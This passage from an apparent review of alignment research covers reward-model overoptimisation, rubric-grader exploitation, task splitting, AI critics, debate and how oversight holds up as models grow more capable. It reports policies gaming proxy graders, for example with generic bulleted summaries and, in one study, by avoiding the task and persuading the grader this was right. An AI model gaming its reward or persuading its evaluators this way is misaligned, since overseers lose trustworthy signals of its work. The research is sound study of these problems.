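Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy with reinforcement learning (PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty) and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged; the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between these selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

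With both methods, the gold reward at first rose with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

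Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gain is largest at d = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers per prompt. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero, so the selected answers are no better on average than answers picked at random, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With these constants, a developer has little reason to go near the peak, because 16 answers already give a gain of 0.99.

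Reinforcement learning offers less protection against going too far. Its formula returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the constants. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far out, a run that lasts about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak loses all its gains.

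Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they checked them for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The team found both formulas by trying different forms, so the formulas describe the curves but don't explain them.

Equal KL divergences also don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. For example, one that switched from American to British spelling could diverge a lot without its answers getting better or worse. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward.

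Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold reward, because noise accounts for the other point. But a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward, so more optimisation never does harm on average. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorem about light-tailed errors.

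Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will learn to reward length. Optimisation can then lengthen answers until the extra length makes them worse. The team had seen this happen in other experiments.

### Proxy size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. With α at 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

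A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same, so the larger policy evidently didn't exploit the proxy's errors any faster. This comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, and they warn that their laws may break down for systems that are.

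Adding a KL penalty is standard practice, but in these experiments it raised only the proxy reward reached at a given divergence, not the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues add that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also overoptimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap in implicit scores. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

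Across seven penalty weights, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty tended to peak after a quarter of the data and then get worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favour either formula.

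The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little sign of it when trained with IPO. A DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. This may explain the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size.

A policy can also exploit errors when it never generates answers for scoring during training, though how it does so is less obvious. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that does not constrain the policy enough. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a twentieth of its earlier value, the gap in implicit scores widens and the loss falls, even though both answers have become less likely. The lost probability must go to other answers, including ones that nobody has compared.

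### Model graders and rubrics

The same divergence appears when a language model does the grading. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold grader. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores. When the smaller models graded without reasoning first, policies trained against them earned steadily higher scores from them while the gold score began to fall.

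A rubric might seem harder to exploit, because it replaces one overall impression with a list of specific checks. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with policies of up to 8 billion parameters and rubrics for medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

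On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheaper grader's score rose to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the gold score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The gold scores fell partly because many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains.

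A gap between two graders' scores may only mean that one grader is stricter, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. They concede that the gold grader's errors might change along with the policy. The criteria that the cheap grader wrongly credited and the policy's increasingly uniform answers also suggest that the policy had learned shortcuts.

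A rubric reward can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these failures separately. When the training grader newly credited a criterion, they counted the credit as an error if a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share of new credits that were errors rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards.

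Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, credited the answer with claims it never made, or accepted text only because it was on the right topic. A stronger grader made fewer of these errors, but the policy could still find them.

Omissions from the rubric were harder to fix. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but almost three points lower for conciseness and nearly one point lower for factual correctness.

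About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to checking facts or penalising faults. The facts that a good answer mentions are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this imbalance as a plausible cause, since they did not test the effect of changing the weights.

In ordinary training, several such flaws act at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the grader. They can then identify when a policy starts to exploit a particular bias and compare how easily policies find different biases.

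### How much data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues derive one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest divergence that the policy may reach. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy and starting policy, the gain can grow at the same rate as this limit. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

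Both limits follow from the fact that the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A KL budget of K is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers, which gives the earlier limit of σ√(2K). The data set the other limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any other answer, so it can do no better than choose the best of these.

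To make full use of a budget K, a developer needs log(2pM) to be about K, so the number of comparisons, M, must grow in proportion to e^K. If p is 1 per cent, a budget of 6.25 requires about 26,000 comparisons and a budget of 10 about 1.1 million. Doubling the gain available at 6.25 would require a budget of 25 and about 3.6 trillion comparisons. A developer who collects ten times as much data should raise the budget by only about 2.3, because a larger increase risks overoptimising the proxy.

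Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The √log M curve explained 97 to 99 per cent for the larger proxies, and about 95 to 96 per cent when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

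The exact formula is uncertain. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, and slightly better when labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiments do clearly show that the returns to extra data diminish very fast.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. It also assumes that the researchers pick the pairs without knowing which will be useful. Online feedback breaks the second assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

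### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train several proxies and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. This helps less when the proxies share mistakes, as they did in the robot-arm experiments. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Yang and colleagues aim for a similar effect with a single grader. At each training step, they ignore a random subset of each rubric's criteria, so no shortcut is sure to be rewarded every time. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average gold score in the last third of training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine. Their smallest policy did not improve on medicine at that setting.

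The remedy produces these gains by slowing the decline and hardly affects the peak. The science run without the remedy had reached 67.5 per cent before it began to fall, so stopping it at its peak would have worked better than continuing with the remedy. Finding the peak normally requires a gold grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that does not need one. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

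Repeated retraining, a form of online feedback, deals with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round covering a distance of about 2.7 gains 1.36, while four rounds covering the same total distance gain 3.24. This assumes that the constants don't change between rounds and that the distances add up. The formula also can't hold for very short rounds.

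*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of this process with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three. The formula also predicts diminishing returns, since the second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. The most robust variant restarted each round from the original policy, but this left less freedom to optimise.

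Each round also takes expert time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) try to learn more from each judgement by having the expert write a detailed critique along with a score. Their proxy, a language model about as capable as the policy, learns to grade from the critiques. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert.

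They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. They then measured how much of that improvement cheaper methods could recover:

| Source of reward | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no help from the expert's critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with expert guidance in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
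| Proxy fine-tuned on the expert's critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Changing the prompt saved the most expert time but often failed. It did no better than the unaided proxy on the experiment plans, and rewriting the rubric after the first update helped little further on the stories. Ye and Benton suspect that prompt changes become less able to correct a proxy's judgement once a policy has been optimised against it.

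Fine-tuning worked much better, but it depended on the written critiques. When a proxy learned only from the expert's scores, overoptimisation began within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. A proxy that learned from the critiques without the scores recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement on the stories. These results cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method. They also concern work that an expert can judge but has too little time for, so they don't address work that is too hard for the expert to judge.

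### A gold model is not a person

All these experiments measure agreement with a model, whereas developers care about agreement with people. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Human labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and a policy can exploit those mistakes too. The experiments can't reproduce this because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that training on an AI grader's judgements optimises a policy for that grader's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

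A policy can also fool the gold model itself. Liu and colleagues trained some of their smaller graders to reason before scoring, and policies trained with these graders earned very high gold scores. When the researchers read the answers, they found a failure that the gold scores alone would not have revealed: the policies had learned to avoid the task and persuade the grader that this was the right response. One such policy, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

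However, the design isolates a single source of error, the proxy's failure to learn the standard behind its labels. That failure alone made the gold reward fall across different gold models, proxies and optimisation methods. Using human labels would add people's mistakes without removing this one. Some evidence also suggests that model graders apply a rubric much as people do. The model graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders, about as high as human graders score with one another.

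This reply is more convincing when the gold reward falls than when it rises. If the gold reward falls as the proxy reward climbs, the proxy has stopped tracking a stronger model whose judgments usually match people's. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found answers that both models score too highly. Liu and colleagues could tell which only by reading the policy's answers.

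## Tests of task splitting and assisted evaluation

Amplification and recursive reward modelling are for work that people can't judge alone, unlike the work in the gold-model experiments, which the evaluator can judge. A test of either method therefore has to show whether help makes people's judgements more accurate, and whether a model trained on those judgements does the work better. Few researchers have tested both in one experiment. Measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, so most researchers have used problems that a program can solve, or texts that only some participants have read in full.

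### Five problems with exact answers

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five problems from computer science. For each, the model X received a list of facts and answered questions about them. In one, the facts described a permutation, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and X had to say where an item would be after up to 63 moves. In the other four, X had to find the value of a variable that depends on other variables, the sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern, the shortest distance between two points in a network, and the label of a group of connected points.

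A short program took the place of the person. To find where item 5 goes in 12 moves, it queried X for where item 5 goes in 6 moves. If X returned 41, the program then queried X for where item 41 goes in 6 moves and used the result as its answer. The program could look up the result of a single move but relied on X for anything longer, and X never received a verified answer to a question about more than one move.

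Finding distances in a network was harder to split into smaller tasks, because the points on the shortest route were not known in advance. To choose a first step, the program took one suggestion from X and a second either from X or at random from the neighbouring points. It then used X to estimate how far each was from the destination and kept the closer one. X's early estimates were worthless, but the program could always check whether two points were adjacent, so X could learn to recognise distances of one, use those to find routes of length two, and so on.

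X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called on the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. For all other questions, the predictor H' imitated how the program split them.

Both methods needed a gradual increase in difficulty. Amplification began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones whenever X's predictions matched at least 85 per cent of the amplified answers. This rule requires no answer key, so a developer could also use it on tasks with no known answers. However, it measures only agreement, so X could meet the threshold even if the amplified answers were all wrong. That did not happen here, although X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified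 system it imitated, and accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting. The losses stayed small enough for learning to continue.

Splitting a problem works less well when the model has had no such training. EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic problems one step at a time. GPT-3 got 66 per cent right with one level of nesting, 39 per cent with two and 17 per cent with three. When it answered in one go, it got only 15, 4 and 2 per cent right.

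Christiano and colleagues list several ways they made their test easier than a real application. A program split the tasks, so the results don't show whether a model could learn the messier ways people split realistic ones. The researchers could check X because an algorithm could compute the answers to every task, which isn't true of the tasks the method is meant for. X imitated the amplified answers instead of maximising a reward learned from them. The training questions already included every kind of subquestion the program would ask. A developer who wanted help with transit designs would have to work out which questions about construction costs or passenger numbers might come up, and train X on those too.

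In this experiment, help improved the answers and a model learned from them. But the researchers had supplied a correct way to split every question, which people would otherwise have to provide.

### People who see only part of a task

Ought (2018), a research organisation, built two web applications to test whether people could do this. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking one another subquestions, while in Relay they could divide the work however they liked. In autumn 2018, programmers used Relay to work on problems in ten-minute turns, and each newcomer saw only the code and notes that earlier players had left. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Some players spent a whole turn reading the notes. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small job that they could do without understanding the rest,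 such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

In 2019 Ought switched from splitting the work itself to splitting the evaluation of work by experts, which is closer to recursive reward modelling.

Ought (2020) reported an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and a few short quotations to support each one. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step of the argument, but not the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

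When participants saw a claim without an argument, their median estimate of the probability that it was true was 50 per cent, for both true and false claims. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, 10 of which were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and its overall accuracy was 69 per cent.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the judgements. The same procedure was 55 per cent accurate on the bare claims, about which the judges knew nothing. The best settings also in effect relied on the most sceptical judge of each step. When the researchers instead used the 25th-percentile estimate and required it to reach 50 per cent, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Judges of the same step disagreed widely, and on average they tended to believe what they read, even when it was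 false.

Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for true claims to succeed, because mistaken doubts build up like the errors in the contract count. Ought combined several judgements of each step to reduce these mistakes, but found the results depended heavily on how it combined them.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. The researchers examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that he discussed the film's politics and that he was excited to see it spread. Together they seemed to prove the claim, but he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations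 from the review, which cannot show that something is absent from it.

Other claims failed because their support was spread across a long passage. One review conveyed its approval through a paragraph that described a series of scenes without praising any of them. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no short extract does. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases, and rebuttals in the expert's own words to help with the missing evidence, but it tested neither remedy.

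Ought concluded that judges who see one step at a time can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The results did not show whether arguments with subclaims worked better than arguments with quotations alone. That comparison matters most for amplification, which depends on being able to answer harder questions by splitting them further. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, noted that the experiments involved no machine learning, so they do not show what a model would have learned from these judgements.

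### Summarising books from summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) combined human judgements with training on a realistic task, summarising whole novels with models from the GPT-3 family. The novels in the training data averaged more than 100,000 words, but the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and paying people to read every book would have been very expensive.

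A fixed program split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage using its summaries of earlier ones. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, producing about 20 summaries of longer stretches of the book. The model merged these, usually in two more rounds, until one summary remained.

Training followed the usual stages of imitation learning from labellers' example summaries, reward modelling from comparisons, and reinforcement learning. Labellers read the original passage when they judged a summary of it, but for summaries higher in the tree they read only the summaries below, without having read the book.

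Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, but they could complete one of the split tasks in 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example. With the labour that went into about 100,000 examples and comparisons, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

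For the final test, the researchers paid people to read 40 whole books, all popular titles from 2020 that were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. More than 5 per cent of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, and Wu and colleagues say the model matched human quality for about 5 per cent of books. On average, its summaries were much worse than people's. They often read like lists of events, and they confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

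Training on people's comparisons helped. The largest model did better after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, although it had also received more data. On single passages, where the researchers could control for the amount of data, a smaller model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 examples. Labellers also produced comparisons about three times as fast as examples.

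But these passages are short enough for a labeller to read in full, so this result is about ordinary reward modelling. The case for task splitting depends on results from the higher levels, where labellers saw only the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the first group of passages in each book and the summary that merged them, and another on the whole tree. The two models summarised whole books about equally well, and the last and most heavily trained version of the whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the version before it. The researchers could not explain the drop or rule out a bug.

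### Why mistakes high in the tree are hard to correct

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance.

The labeller at the next level up would see this proposal in the text to be summarised. Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against the text that the model had received, not against the book. A labeller who followed these instructions perfectly could still reward the mistake, because a summary that repeated the proposal would count as accurate and one that left it out would seem to have missed a major event.

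Feedback on the finished summary did not reach the source of the error either, because each summary was rewarded separately. If readers complained about an imaginary proposal in the finished summary, the training procedure could not lower the reward for the passage summary that introduced it. A person with access to the tree could trace the error by hand, which Wu and colleagues count as an advantage of the method, but this was not part of the labellers' task.

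Judgements were also less reliable at higher levels. Labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Each new version of the model also wrote slightly different passage summaries, so the higher levels received inputs that differed from those they had trained on. In practice, more training on passages tended to improve the level above, perhaps because it gave that level better summaries to work from.

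Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. That would have been much closer to recursive reward modelling, in which an assistant's report helps the user judge the work but doesn't replace the work. They decided against it because the models could read so little at once and the labellers' task would have become harder. Current language models can read an entire novel without having it split up, but the task still has to be split for a labeller with 15 minutes.

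Even with perfect labellers, a fixed way of splitting would lose information. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a character's resentment may build through details too small for any chapter summary to include. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested whether their summaries could answer questions about a book. They judged that the ordinary summaries clearly answered 10 of 100 questions. When they gave the model the question at every level of summarisation, so that it could keep whatever seemed relevant, the number rose to 29. Amplification in which a person chooses the subquestions should therefore preserve more of what matters than a program that splits every book the same way.

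### Help from critics and chat assistants

Other researchers have given the evaluator an assistant instead of splitting the task. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries, using human-written critiques as examples. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than labellers who did not. The critiques helped them find ordinary mistakes in summaries by models and people, and flaws in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

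Finding more flaws does not necessarily mean judging better. A reward model learns from judgements about which of two summaries is better overall, and a critic that lists five trivial faults in the better one could lead a labeller to choose the other. The number of flaws found measures the critic's help well only if the labeller weighs them sensibly.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. Their measurements suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express as critiques. This weakens the argument from complexity theory, because an assistant may detect that a plan is bad without giving the user an objection they can check.

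Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the method to computer code in 2024. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that a model had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. People then compared critiques of the code, and the critic model learned from these comparisons through ordinary reward modelling. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to those of human contractors in 63 per cent of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than the contractors. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data, in examples that earlier reviewers had rated flawless.

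The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. A person who can run the code or trace through it has some protection against false reports, but less when the critic's claim is too hard to check.

The code critic corresponds to the first step of recursive reward modelling. The second step would be to train a coding model on the assisted judgements and check whether its code improves. When OpenAI published the work, it said it was starting to bring such critics into its labelling process, but the paper does not measure the effect on a trained model. Saunders and colleagues did not take the second step for summaries either.

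Testing whether assistance helps people reach the right verdict requires someone who knows the right verdict. In 2022 Sam Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic described an experimental design for this, based on an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. They choose tasks on which experts succeed but non-experts and the model both fail on their own. The non-experts then try to get good answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers are used only to mark the results at the end. The design is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

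Their first test used multiple-choice exam questions from specialist subjects, and questions about long stories that participants had too little time to read. Participants could chat with a language model that they knew to be unreliable. With its help, they did substantially better on both tasks than they did alone. They also did better than the model did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

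Bowman and colleagues called this a trivial baseline. The model had no incentive to mislead the participants, who could often catch a mistake by asking it to explain itself or by noticing a contradiction. The design also lets participants retrain the model as they go, but this test involved no training. It therefore shows that help can improve judgements on questions with known answers, but does not show how a model would behave after learning to satisfy those participants.

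### Debates before weaker judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters had read but the judges had not. Each debater argued for a different answer and could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent without a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

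These judges lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting the text. Quotations can't supply the ability that a judge needs to follow a proof. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in 2024, using weaker language models as judges. Debate again beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything but was less capable than the debaters.

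They also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Judges did better with debate on every kind of task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is a demanding test of consultancy. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often with debate. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the improvement was smaller than in earlier studies.

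Neither group used the judges' verdicts to update a model's parameters. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues did so in 2024, again with questions about long texts. They trained language models to win debates against copies of themselves, and a model judge's answers became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. This is evidence that competition can help the judge reach true answers when models are trained to persuade, at least when the text is available to settle the dispute. However, the judge was a model, and the study did not use the trained debaters to help supervise a more capable system.

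### The gap between supervisor and model

All these results depend on how much more capable the model is than its supervisor. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied how weaker models can train a stronger one without human evaluators. They trained several weak models in turn on easy questions with known answers, with each new model concentrating on the parts earlier ones had got wrong. They then trained a stronger model on the weak models' combined answers to hard questions. The stronger model's results improved by up to 3.2 per cent on questions similar to the training data, and by about 2.3 per cent on less familiar ones. A weak supervisor can thus become more useful without a critic or task splitting, though the gains were modest.

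Joshua Engels and colleagues measured the gap more directly in 2025. They treated oversight as a game between a supervisor and a model that tries to defeat it, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. They used four games: debate, a search by the supervisor for a backdoor (a hidden vulnerability) in code, the party game Mafia, in which some players conceal their roles, and a simulated war. For each game, they fitted a curve relating oversight skill to general capability. The curve is flat for models too weak to play, then rises, and flattens again once further capability makes no difference.

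They then used these curves to study a chain like the one in recursive reward modelling, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. For example, a supervisor might have a 10 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a model far above it, and a 60 per cent chance with one a quarter of the way up. A chain of four such shorter steps would succeed about 13 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the single large step.

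Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for a total gap of 400 points of general Elo. In an ordinary Elo system, the stronger player wins about 91 per cent of games at that gap. The chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the backdoor game and 9.4 per cent in the war game. The rates fell further with larger gaps.

The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the chance of successful oversight depends as much on the task as on the gap. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from fitted curves and a model of how the steps combine. Neither Engels and colleagues nor the other researchers whose experiments appear above trained a chain of models, in which a first agent helps people judge a second and the second then helps them judge a third. The book-summary experiment came closest, but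 the added training at higher levels brought no measurable benefit.

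## Experiments on the mistakes of human evaluators

When people approve an answer that only seems good, training rewards the model for it. To measure how often this happens, researchers choose questions whose answers they know and ask people who don't know the answers to judge a model's responses. They can then compare how many responses are correct with how many are approved, and calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. If 50 of 100 answers are correct both before and after training, but evaluators approve 55 before and 65 after, training has made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

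Most training data come without an answer key, so developers usually check only how often raters agree with one another.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers without giving them the screening test. These labellers agreed with one another on 77.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened group. The test selected people who were good at spotting harmful content and sensitive to different groups' preferences, but this selection evidently did not make the group's choices more uniform.

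Agreement between raters is mostly no higher in newer studies. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, used native English speakers with degrees who had passed a qualification test. Their average agreement was 67.0 per cent, ranging from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent across 11 kinds of task. They could also declare a tie, which makes exact agreement harder. The student raters for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70 per cent of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86 per cent about which was less harmful.

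A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, which implies that p is about 0.83. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The model predicts 78 per cent if the researchers erred as often as the labellers. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like independent error or individual taste, which voting can average out. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most raters share, and such a mistake raises the agreement rate.

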